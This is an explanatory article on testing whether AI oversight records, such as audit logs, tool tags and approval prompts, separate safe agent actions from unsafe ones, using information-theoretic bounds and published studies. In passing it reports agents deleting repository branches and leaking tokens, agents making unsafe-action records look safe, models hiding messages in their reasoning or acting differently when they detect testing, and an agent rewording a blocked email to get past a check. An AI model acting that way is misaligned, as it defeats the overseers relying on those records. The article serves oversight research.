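# Testing whether AI oversight records can tell safe cases from unsafe ones

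## What oversight records are for, and what it means for one to tell cases apart

Companies that build or run AI systems keep logs of individual actions, labels on the software tools a model can use, reports on new models and notes on accidents. An oversight record is any stored item meant to help someone judge whether an AI system, or one of its actions, was safe. The case is the single action, run, model or incident that the record is about.

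Records matter more as AI agents spread. An agent is a language model that acts through software, so it can run commands, edit files and send messages, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. Hardly anyone watches every step, so reviewers, auditors and regulators mostly work from the record. The record helps them only if records of unsafe cases differ from records of safe ones. Discrimination is the degree to which they differ (here the word doesn't refer to unfair treatment of people). A record can have very little discrimination even if it looks impressive in most other respects.

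### The main kinds of record

Software writes an audit log automatically, one entry per event. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI inside large companies, gives a typical example. Each time the software checks an action against company policy, it stores the policy version, the attributes it evaluated, the decision to allow, block or modify the action, a reason code and the time. Security staff and outside examiners read such logs when something has gone wrong. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Kostakis Bouzoukas writes that an examination starts with a request for the record of one specific case.

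A safety tag describes a tool before anyone uses it. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and a tool's maker can set the destructiveHint tag to warn that the tool may delete or overwrite things. The user's application relies on this tag, and so on the maker's honesty, to decide whether to ask for confirmation before running the tool. According to the standard's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every tag is only a hint, and an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files.

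Developers write model cards and system cards, each of which covers a whole model. A model card describes the model's behavior and limits for people who want to build on it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card for models that anyone can download, with sections on the model's ancestry, alignment and safety evaluation, and a contact for safety concerns. A system card is a fuller report on a model and the safeguards around it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model in two configurations, and Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Customers and outside researchers rely on the card because they cannot inspect the model themselves.

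A written reason explains a decision, and either a person or an AI model may write it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's riskier commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent receives a reason when a command is blocked and then looks for a safer route, so AI models both write and read this record.

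An incident report describes a case that has already gone wrong. Anthropic keeps an internal log of these reports. In one, an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic's engineers used examples from this log to illustrate what auto mode should block.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

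Suppose an agent must ask a person for permission before it runs a command, and the log stores the answer in a field named "approved". Almost every entry is "yes". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern in practice, with Claude Code users approving 97% of permission prompts.

The field exists, which can't be assumed. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled 2,766 tools and found that 58.8% had no safety tags. Developers mostly tagged either every tool on a server (72 servers) or none (122 servers).

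Every entry also has a value in this field, but a complete field can still provide almost no information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) counted the tags on 98,291 MCP tools. The destructive tag had a value on 65.8% of them, but it only means something for tools that change their surroundings, and just 12.9% of all tools had a value that applied. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every field on each of them. Both surveys measured whether tags were present, and the second also measured how much they varied. Neither compared the tags with what the tools do, so neither measured discrimination.

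Integrity means that nobody has altered the record since it was written. Engineers can secure it by linking log entries cryptographically, so that later changes are visible. Integrity preserves a recorded "yes" but adds no information to it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sets a demanding standard for audit records: they should have a fixed structure, be complete, show any tampering, and allow reconstruction even from partial information. The standard does not include discrimination, so a company could meet all four requirements with a log in which safe and unsafe actions look alike.

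A record has answerability if someone can work out the answer to a stated question from its contents. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, separates this from integrity and argues that a log may be tamper-evident and still leave the legally important question open, because it lacks the categories and relations on which the answer depends. Whether the "approved" field is answerable depends on the question, since it shows whether somebody clicked "yes" but not what they agreed to. As *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out, a log entry that Alice approved something does not identify the artifact, execution path or policy version that her approval covered.

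Bouzoukas proposes a "proof drill" for this property, in which staff pick one recent case and try to rebuild it from stored records within a set time, perhaps 72 hours, in a form that an independent reviewer can follow. The drill is sensible, but it covers one case at a time, so a company could pass it every month without learning whether its dangerous cases leave different records from its harmless ones.

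A record can also discriminate between safe and unsafe actions without making the question of whether an action was safe answerable. If unsafe actions happened mostly at three in the morning, the timestamps would discriminate, and an auditor would do well to start with actions taken around that time. But the timestamps would not establish that any particular action was unsafe. Janssen similarly allows that a record without the necessary content can raise a suspicion but cannot establish the finding.

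The 97% approval rate doesn't show whether the "approved" field distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones. Two companies could each log 10,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe, and each enter "no" for 300. If the first company's refusals fall at random, about 3 of them land on unsafe actions and 297 on safe ones. If the second company's refusals include all 100 unsafe actions, its log is excellent for finding them, while the first company's is useless. Both logs show 97% approval, and nobody could tell from the logs alone which one is useful.

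### What a test has to measure

The difference between the two companies is ground truth, which is knowledge of whether each case was safe, obtained independently of the record. That independence is easy to lose. To test auto mode, Anthropic's engineers collected 52 dangerous actions from real sessions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. This is a reasonable way to test an AI model that approves commands, but it would be a bad way to test the "approved" field, because the employees' refusals helped decide which actions counted as dangerous.

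A test also needs a reader, which is the person, program or AI model that judges a case from its record. The simplest reader flags every "no" as unsafe and passes every "yes". The hit rate is the share of unsafe cases that this reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases it flags. At the first company both rates are 3%. They are equal, as they are for any record without discrimination. At the second, the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is about 2%. A more skilful reader could also use other fields, but *The Oversight Gap* (2026) proves that the difference between safe and unsafe records limits what any reader can achieve.

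Anthropic measured the hit rate in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic reported no false-alarm rate from matched harmless prompts, so the experiment does not fully measure discrimination. The closest substitute is the 3% of prompts that ordinary users refuse. The comparison is rough because the testers were paid to work in an artificial environment, while ordinary users were doing their own work, but it suggests that a "no" has some value early on and very little by the end of a long session.

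This is partly because many approvals involve no judgment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a script named setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. People can refuse, though, and Anthropic found that when Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.

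Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in a user study, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each from a simulated agent, half of which violated the user's instructions. In the paper's opening example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the recipient is approved, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

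Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones. A reader who flags every refusal would therefore have a hit rate of 45.0% and a false-alarm rate of 8.3%. The "approved" field did help tell the two kinds of request apart, but a reader relying on it would miss more than half of the unsafe ones. With an interface that showed the history and the combined effect of the action, the hit rate rose to 75.8% and the false-alarm rate to 14.2%. Hossain and colleagues report both numbers because an interface can reduce unsafe approvals, and so raise the hit rate, simply by making people reject everything.

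Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, a far higher share than in ordinary use. This share, called the base rate, affects how likely a flagged case is to be unsafe, even when the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same. If the conventional prompt's two rates held for 10,000 actions with a base rate of 1%, reviewers would refuse 45 of the 100 unsafe actions and 825 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only about one refusal in nineteen would point to a real problem. The other 55 unsafe actions would be among more than 9,000 entries marked "yes".

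### What EU law requires

The best-known legal duties on oversight records are in the European Union's AI Act, and they apply to "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification. Under Article 12 (official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page), these systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations where the system may present a risk, support monitoring after the system reaches the market, and let the organisations that use the system monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include at least the following: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

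Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it, according to the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard it is to enforce a duty of awareness and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

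Neither article requires a test of whether records distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones, sets a hit rate or false-alarm rate, or describes a procedure for comparing the two kinds of record. Article 12 comes closest, with its purpose of identifying risky situations. A regulator could argue that a log in which every case looks the same defeats that purpose, but the article gives no measure for showing this. The appliedAI Institute observes that the Act does not specify which data to record. Janssen finds a stronger basis for the argument in Article 14 because, in Janssen's view, a record that cannot be used to answer the relevant question is not evidence that effective oversight was possible.

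These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Its preamble attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of national arrangements for assessing compliance. Standards could in principle still provide the test that the articles lack.

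### What else records are good for

A record that doesn't distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones may still be worth keeping, most obviously to show who was responsible. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, stores each safety decision with its policy basis, the evidence consulted, the outcome and where responsibility for it lay. Bouzoukas wants every case file to name an owner for review and escalation, and the biometric rule in Article 12 requires records to name the people who checked a match.

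The "approved" field can serve this purpose even if every entry is "yes". After an accident, the company can see that Alice gave permission and ask her what she saw on the screen. This doesn't depend on how often Bob and Carol also clicked "yes", but the name has to be right and the entry has to show what she was approving, which are matters of integrity and answerability.

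## How much a record can reveal: the mathematics

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe. Each log entry has two fields, A and B, and each field is either "normal" or "escalated". Field A is "escalated" for 5% of both safe and unsafe actions. Field B is "escalated" for 5% of safe actions and 60% of unsafe ones.

A is useless for finding unsafe actions and B is fairly good, although they would look much the same to someone scrolling through the log, since A has 500 escalations and B has 555. An auditor can use statistics to calculate a number for how good B is that holds for every possible reader, instead of trying out readers one by one.

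### The limit on any reader

That number comes from the total variation distance, or TV. For any set of possible records, some share of safe cases and some share of unsafe cases have records in the set. TV is the largest gap between those two shares across all possible sets. For field A the gap is always zero. For field B the gap is largest for the set of "escalated" entries, which covers 60% of the unsafe actions and 5% of the safe ones, so TV is 0.55.

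*The Oversight Gap*, by Xin Xu of Carnegie Mellon University, uses TV to limit what a reader can achieve. Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of safe cases correctly passed, can never exceed 1/2 + TV/2. The proof takes four steps:

1. A reader passes some records and flags the rest. Whatever the reader's method, only the set of records that it passes affects its score.
2. Let s be the share of safe cases whose records are in that set, and u the share of unsafe cases whose records are in it. The reader correctly passes a share s of the safe cases, and its hit rate is 1 − u.
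3. Balanced accuracy is the average of these, (s + 1 − u)/2, which equals 1/2 + (s − u)/2.
4. The difference s − u is the gap for one particular set. TV is the largest gap for any set, so balanced accuracy is at most 1/2 + TV/2.

A reader who sometimes guesses at random can't exceed the limit, because such a reader is a mixture of readers with fixed verdicts and scores no higher than the best of them. A reader reaches the limit by flagging each record that is more common among unsafe cases than among safe ones and passing the others. With field B, this means flagging every escalation, which gives a balanced accuracy of (60% + 95%)/2 = 77.5%. With field A, the best possible score is 50%, the same as guessing.

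The proof holds for a reader of any skill, so a more capable AI model cannot raise the limit. More evidence can raise it, because a reviewer who also phones the engineer on duty, for example, is judging from a richer record with its own TV.

The inequality is old, and Xu calls it the classical Bayes bound for equal priors and equal costs. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) similarly used TV to bound the performance of every possible detector of AI-written text. It also pointed out that an adversary can lower TV by imitating human writing. Likewise, if an agent learns to make the records of its unsafe actions resemble those of safe ones, TV falls and so does the best reader's score.

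In reply, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proved that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as a detector sees more samples from the same source. This helps an auditor when the case is a whole agent with many log entries. Suppose a compromised agent triggers field B on 60% of its actions and a sound one on 5%, independently each time. With one entry, the auditor can reach a balanced accuracy of at most 77.5%. With ten, flagging any agent that has three or more escalations gives 98.8%. Ten entries of field A would still allow only 50%.

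### Three ways to fall short

Xu adds a way to use the classical bound to measure the "oversight gap", which is the difference between the bound and the balanced accuracy that a particular reader achieves. Measuring the gap requires knowing TV, so Xu constructs test cases with a known TV. In these cases, a service holds several customers' data and sometimes shows one customer a value belonging to another.

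Xu also splits a reader's total shortfall from 100% into three parts, using a restricted version of TV. This version, TV-K, is the largest gap for any set of records that someone with a given body of knowledge could pick out.

- What the record does not contain costs 1/2 − TV/2.
- What the reader does not know costs (TV − TV-K)/2.
- What the reader fails to use costs 1/2 + TV-K/2, minus the balanced accuracy that the reader achieves.

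The three add up to exactly 1 minus balanced accuracy, and none can be negative. Suppose the log stores field B as the codes 17 and 42, and a reviewer who has no key to the codes guesses. The reviewer's balanced accuracy is 50%. Of the 50 points lost, 22.5 are due to the record and 27.5 to the missing key. Suppose instead that the reviewer has the key but is tired and flags only half of the escalations, picked at random. The hit rate is 30%, the false-alarm rate 2.5% and the balanced accuracy 63.75%. Of the 36.25 points lost, 22.5 are still due to the record, none are due to a missing key, and 13.75 are lost because the reviewer didn't use information that they had.

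The distinction is useful because each loss has a different remedy. A company can fix the first only by recording something else. It can fix the second by giving reviewers a key or reference data, and the third by giving them better instructions or perhaps fewer entries each.

Xu's test cases isolate the second and third losses. In one condition, the leaked value is of the wrong kind, such as a delivery address that reads "O+". Anyone knows that a blood type isn't an address, so any loss there comes from failing to use the record, and AI monitors lost a great deal. In a control condition, the leaked value is always the same plausible entry, which Xu's software had chosen. TV is 1 because anyone who knows which entry was chosen can identify the leak. A reader with only general knowledge can do no better than 50%, and all of that loss comes from missing knowledge.

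Outside such constructed cases, distinguishing the second loss from the third is partly a matter of judgment. A reviewer without the key to codes 17 and 42 might guess that the rarer code is the alarm. The tester decides whether to count that guess as available knowledge, and this decision moves 27.5 points from one loss to the other.

The idea of restricting a distance to what a limited reader can see has precedents. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes a distance between two distributions that depends on how rich a chosen class of classifiers is, and that becomes TV when the class is rich enough. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans even though an eavesdropper with limited computing power can't extract that information.

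*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for AI monitors that read another model's written reasoning. An "information gap" is a monitor's failure to work out from the reasoning what the model will do. An "elicitation error" is a failure to judge the result correctly even when the monitor knows it. These correspond only roughly to Xu's second and third losses, but they suggest the unusual remedy of having a model monitor its own reasoning, since it would then have no information gap. This would explain an earlier finding that a model trained to hide messages in its reasoning is best monitored by itself.

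### Likelihood ratios, entropy and mutual information

TV summarises a whole record. A single entry is interpreted by its likelihood ratio, which is the entry's rate in unsafe cases divided by its rate in safe ones. An escalation in field B has a likelihood ratio of 60%/5% = 12. A "normal" entry in field B has a ratio of 40%/95%, or about 0.42, which is mild evidence of safety. Both values of field A have a ratio of 1.

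Before anyone reads field B, the odds that an action is unsafe are 1 to 99. An escalation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio of 12, which makes them 12 to 99, a probability of 10.8%.

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) explains entropy as average surprise. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit and a certain event carries none. In field A, an escalation carries 4.3 bits and occurs 5% of the time, while "normal" carries 0.07 bits and occurs 95% of the time, which gives an average of 0.29 bits. The same calculation gives 0.31 bits for field B, so entropy barely distinguishes a useless field from a good one.

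Mutual information, the average amount by which reading the record reduces uncertainty about the case, does separate them. Since 1% of actions are unsafe, the entropy of "safe or unsafe" is 0.081 bits before reading. The probability that an action is unsafe stays at 1% whatever the entry in field A, so field A's mutual information is zero.

For field B, an escalation raises the probability to 10.8%, which has an entropy of 0.494 bits. A normal entry lowers it to 0.42%, with an entropy of 0.039 bits. Since 5.55% of entries are escalations, the average remaining entropy is 0.0555 × 0.494 + 0.9445 × 0.039, or about 0.065 bits. Field B therefore removes about 0.016 of the 0.081 bits, or a fifth.

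| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions escalated (of 9,900) | 495 | 495 |
| Unsafe actions escalated (of 100) | 5 | 60 |
| Entropy of the field | 0.29 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Likelihood ratio of an escalation | 1 | 12 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.55 |
| Best balanced accuracy | 50% | 77.5% |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.016 bits |

An escalation increases the reader's uncertainty from 0.081 to 0.494 bits. It is still useful, because the reader was nearly sure that the action was safe and now has a real doubt. Uncertainty only has to fall on average over all entries.

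A field can vary a great deal and still be uninformative. A field that never varies has no entropy, so it can't carry mutual information either. Measuring how much a field varies can therefore show that it is useless, but not that it is useful. Anwar and colleagues prove a version of this for written reasoning. They show that the reasoning must carry some information about the model's output to help a monitor, but that this isn't sufficient. For instance, the reasoning might make clear which algorithm a program will use without indicating whether the program cheats on its tests.

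In one of Benish's medical examples, doctors can read a heart tracing taken during exercise in six grades of abnormality or only as positive or negative. Reducing it to positive or negative loses about a third of the information for most base rates. A company that logs only "escalated" when its monitor produced a graded risk score is probably losing information in the same way.

The other example, a study of 1,057 patients with suspected blood clots in the leg, shows how tests can overlap. The initial uncertainty was 0.680 bits. A risk index alone removed 0.111 bits and a blood test alone removed 0.125, but together they removed only 0.197 because they provided some of the same information. Adding up the mutual information of separate log fields can therefore overstate how much information the whole log provides. It can also understate the total, as in another of Benish's examples, where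 two tests together provide more information than the sum of their separate contributions.

### Why a good field produces mostly false alarms

Only 60 of field B's 555 escalations are unsafe actions, and the rest are false alarms, because only 1% of all actions are unsafe. If half of all actions were unsafe, 92% of the escalations would be correct. A 1% base rate would also make most of the refusals in Hossain and colleagues' user study false alarms.

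Mutual information changes with the base rate too. Field B removes 0.016 bits of uncertainty at a base rate of 1% and 0.28 bits at 50%, while its TV is 0.55 at both. TV or the two underlying rates are therefore safer for comparing the logs of two companies with different base rates.

Plain accuracy is an even worse measure. A reader who passes all 10,000 actions is right 99% of the time. One who flags field B's escalations is right only 94.65% of the time, despite catching 60 unsafe actions that the first reader misses. Following up all 555 alarms means 495 wasted investigations to find those 60 unsafe actions. That is worthwhile if missing an unsafe action is more than 8.25 times as bad as a wasted investigation, which is easily true when the action deletes production data.

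In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made the classic argument about base rates for computer security logs. He imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected the security officer to start ignoring alarms long before they became that unreliable.

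The hit rate mattered much less than the false-alarm rate in his calculation. Lowering the hit rate from 100% to 70%, at the stricter false-alarm rate, only reduced the share of alarms that were real from 66% to 58%. For Field B, too, raising the hit rate from 60% to 100% would increase that share only from 11% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would increase it to 55%.

A second field can therefore help. If another field had the same two rates as B and erred independently of it, the likelihood ratio when both fields escalate would be 144, and 59% of the cases they both escalate would be real. But requiring both to escalate would lower the hit rate to 36%, and two fields that the same software writes about the same action are unlikely to err independently.

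### Properties that take two runs to establish

For some safety properties, even a complete and accurate record of a single run may not show whether the property holds. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free or busy but must not let the reasons influence what it offers. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free in both runs, so either offer is acceptable on its own. The fault is that the offer changed with the confidential reason, which is visible only by comparing the two runs.

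Computer scientists call this a 2-safety property, meaning that it takes two runs to prove a violation. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violations of this kind. The rule requires two runs with the same permitted information to lead to the same disclosure. A single run can't differ from itself, so it always obeys the rule, and flagging it would be a false alarm.

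Nine AI models also took this test as judges, with 30 trials each. When the judges screened one action at a time, eight never blocked the scheduling violation, and the ninth blocked it in 3 trials (and a harmless control in 1). When the same models saw both runs, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials, and the other flagged it in 17. The results table has no matching column for harmless pairs, so it gives no false-alarm rate for judges who saw both runs.

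The proof does not rule out monitors that tolerate false alarms. Xu warns against confusing two claims. The logical claim is that any single record could have come from some compliant system or from some violating one. TV = 0 is the stronger claim that two actual populations of records have the same distribution. An assistant that tends to apologise awkwardly when it is hiding an interview would leave single-run records with a TV above zero, and a reader could exploit that difference. If TV is zero for single runs, each record carries no information on its own, though the pair together may show whether the system complied.

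Checking whether a model behaves differently when observed also requires comparing two runs. A transcript of good behavior in a safety test can't show what the same model would have done without the signs of a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked too often that it was being tested.

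Counting such remarks is a weak substitute for a second run. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A correct answer afterwards doesn't prove that the model had noticed during the task. Still, an auditor who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests, even though it identified them more often when asked.

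Zhao, Xu (a different Xu) and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, made the comparison with actual runs. Their agents worked in an isolated test environment, behind a gate that acted on a monitor's risk scores. Zhao and colleagues used logs from agents that had not been told about the gate to predict how often runs would abort. They then announced the gate in the prompt and repeated the same tasks with the same random seeds. Of the 400 runs, 181 aborted, more than predicted. When the gate was not announced, the results were consistent with the prediction, which suggests that the announcement changed the agents' behavior.

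### How many replays randomness demands

Language models usually involve some randomness, so two runs can differ by chance. If the scheduling assistant sometimes offers slot 10 and sometimes slot 11 regardless of the meeting, one pair of differing runs doesn't show that the meeting affected the choice. Xu shows that when the same responses are possible under both conditions, no finite number of runs can prove a difference with certainty, so testers have to compare how often each response occurs.

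Let ε be the TV between the responses under the two conditions. Xu proves that detecting a difference of this size with a fixed reliability takes on the order of 1/ε² replays per condition, and that no test can improve on this order of growth. Suppose the assistant offers slot 10 in 50% of runs when the meeting is ordinary and in 60% when it is confidential, so that ε is 0.1. An estimate of such a percentage from 25 replays is typically off by about 10 points, which is as large as the difference itself. With 100 replays the typical error is 5 points, and with 400 it is 2.5. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of replays, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. Detecting a difference of one percentage point would take tens of thousands. One replay per condition is enough only when each condition always produces its own fixed response.

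That calculation covers a response with two possible values. When there are m possible responses and the tester doesn't know how often each one normally occurs, Xu uses a result from Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013), *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*. The number of samples needed grows as the larger of m^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and m^(1/2)/ε², where ε is now twice the TV. Leaving constant factors aside, an ε of 0.1 takes about 200 samples with four possible responses and about 215,000 with a million. A tester can therefore collect enough samples to compare one field with a few values, but generally not enough to compare free text word for word.

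Replays must also recreate the original conditions. Zhao and colleagues study rerunning an agent from a saved state to see what it would have done after a refusal that isn't in its log. Suppose 40% of runs need such a rerun, the reruns differ from live behavior by a total variation distance of up to 0.05, and the true rate of harm is two percentage points below the permitted maximum. The error from the reruns could be as large as 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, which equals the two-point margin. By their theorem, no number of reruns can then reliably certify that the system is below the maximum.

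### Comparing more fields can lower accuracy

A tester with two runs still has to choose which fields to compare. Xu analyses a simple rule that flags the pair if any chosen field differs. Coverage, P, is the share of leaks that show up in the chosen fields. Stability, β, is the chance that none of those fields changes between two harmless runs.

With no leak, the rule raises a false alarm whenever some field changes by accident, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − β. With a leak, the rule is certain to catch the share P that falls in the chosen fields. It flags the rest only if a field happens to change by accident, so the hit rate is P + (1 − P)(1 − β). Averaging the hit rate with the share of harmless pairs passed gives

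balanced accuracy = ½(1 + P × β).

A tester who compares a few steady fields, with coverage 0.6 and stability 0.95, gets 78.5%. One who adds fields until coverage reaches 0.9, but lets stability fall to 0.5, gets 72.5%. The hit rate rises from 62% to 95%, but the false-alarm rate goes from 5% to 50%.

The formula also determines whether adding a field helps. A field that would raise coverage from 0.6 to 0.7 is worth adding only if it changes by accident in fewer than about 14% of harmless pairs. If all fields are equally likely to carry a leak and each changes by accident in 10% of harmless pairs, the best number to compare is nine or ten, however many exist. Comparing that many gives a balanced accuracy of 58.7% when there are 20 fields in total and 50.9% when there are 200.

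This loss is consistent with the earlier limit. Extra fields can never lower TV, because a reader can always ignore them. The loss comes from a rule that treats every difference as equally suspicious. A reader who weighed each difference by its likelihood ratio would avoid it, but would need to know how often each field changes in safe and unsafe cases, which testers seldom know. Xu's formula also assumes that fields change independently of one another, but real fields often change together.

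A practical remedy is to compare meanings instead of wording. Two runs may phrase an offer differently and still offer the same slot, so the slot varies much less than the sentence. Pandey and colleagues learned this when they tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 let confidential reasons influence its scheduling. Their first analysis found a statistically significant leak that held up across random seeds, but the raw outputs showed that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that varied with the phrasing. When they compared the offered slots instead, they found no leak in 80 episodes.

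## What a log must contain before it can answer a safety question

Janssen describes an organisation that runs two AI agents. Agent A may read files in a "deal room", which holds confidential information that could move share prices. Agent B may send messages to a trading desk. The organisation has to keep this information from its traders, so there is supposed to be an information barrier between the two.

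Suppose the log shows that A read a file at 10:02 and B sent a message at 10:05, and that the software permitted both. B may have sent the traders a holiday rota or a summary of the file. The log would be the same either way, so an auditor couldn't tell from it whether the barrier held.

### Categories and relations

Janssen proposes that a log can be used to answer a yes-or-no question about specific events and how they are connected only if it records the relevant category of each event and the relation between the events. Here, the log must record that the file was confidential and that the message went to traders (the categories), and whether the message drew on the file (the relation).

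| | Log of actions only | Log that meets the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02, agent A | Read a file, permitted | Read a confidential deal-room file, permitted |
| 10:05, agent B | Sent a message, permitted | Sent a message to the trading desk, using text from the file A read at 10:02, permitted |

If the log recorded only the categories, the auditor would see a read of a confidential file followed three minutes later by a message to traders, which is suspicious but could be a coincidence. The auditor would know that the message drew on a file, but not that the file was confidential, if the log recorded only the relation.

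The log doesn't need a labelled field for each of these, since Janssen accepts any equivalent form. A log with the full text of the file and the message might be enough, because an auditor could compare them.

Similarly, a log of an action doesn't show whether a person could have stopped it, because it doesn't show whether anyone had the authority to intervene, or whether they had ten minutes or a tenth of a second to do so. An entry showing that an agent used someone's delegated authority also doesn't establish that the authority was still valid at that moment.

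A stricter definition of the barrier could also require that B's messages not depend on the confidential files in any way. Checking this requires comparing runs, as with the scheduling assistant that offered a different slot when its user had a confidential interview. Tracking where data goes needs only one run, but it misses anything that travels outside the tracked channels. Janssen's examples include a summary that loses its link to the source and a person who reads one screen and types into another.

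Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient. A log that meets it can still be incomplete or false. Nobody has tested the criterion yet, although Janssen has planned an experiment with three expert panels.

The criterion is nearly true by definition, because a question about categories and relations can't be answered without them. But one of Janssen's questions, whether protected data left a controlled environment, seems to need only categories. It is safer to say that the log must contain whatever the question refers to. This is still worth checking before an agent goes live, because an organisation often can't recover a missing field afterwards.

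### Logging an action without its details

A log can include every action and still omit what the auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but leaves out the query and the data that came back. The entry would look the same whether the agent had counted last month's orders or copied every customer's address.

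A log can omit a policy-relevant action or record it without all the required fields. Two proposed measures separate these problems. Action Coverage Rate is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the log. Record Fidelity is the average share of required fields that the log preserves for the policy-relevant actions it includes.

Suppose an agent makes 200 database calls, and reconstructing each one takes five fields: the tool, the query, the result, the caller and the approval. A log that stores only the tool's name for every call has 100% coverage and 20% fidelity. A log that stores all five fields for 120 calls and nothing for the other 80 has 60% coverage and 100% fidelity. Neither number is safe to report alone, because coverage doesn't measure how many fields are missing from a recorded call, and fidelity is averaged only over recorded calls.

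Neither coverage nor fidelity can be calculated from the log alone. Calculating coverage requires knowing how many actions took place, including those that left no entry, and estimating that number for a running system is a separate problem. Calculating fidelity requires someone to decide which fields are necessary.

Nian and colleagues also prove that if a log omits a field that a rule requires, nobody can check the rule from the log, however many events it contains. One of their rules forbids an outside network call after an agent has accessed a certain class of data, unless the data has been sanitised. If the log doesn't record the class of data, the verdict is "undecidable", which they treat as a third outcome beside "comply" and "violate".

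They acknowledge that this isn't a deep result. It also depends on a strict meaning of "required". For example, if a rule demands both an approval and an internal recipient, an email to an outsider breaks the rule whether or not the log has an approval field.

Sometimes the log is missing an event that an auditor needs in order to interpret another one. In another of their examples, an agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them.

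Storing more detail doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report that their own tool, which checks each call and stores its arguments, output and policy decision, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Privacy is a harder problem, which they leave unresolved, because a log with full query results also contains the customers' addresses. They have not used their measures to fully audit a deployed system, and they don't say how high coverage or fidelity should be.

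### When a claim can be checked

Companies usually make claims about many actions at once, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies four things:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
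- the rule for reaching a verdict

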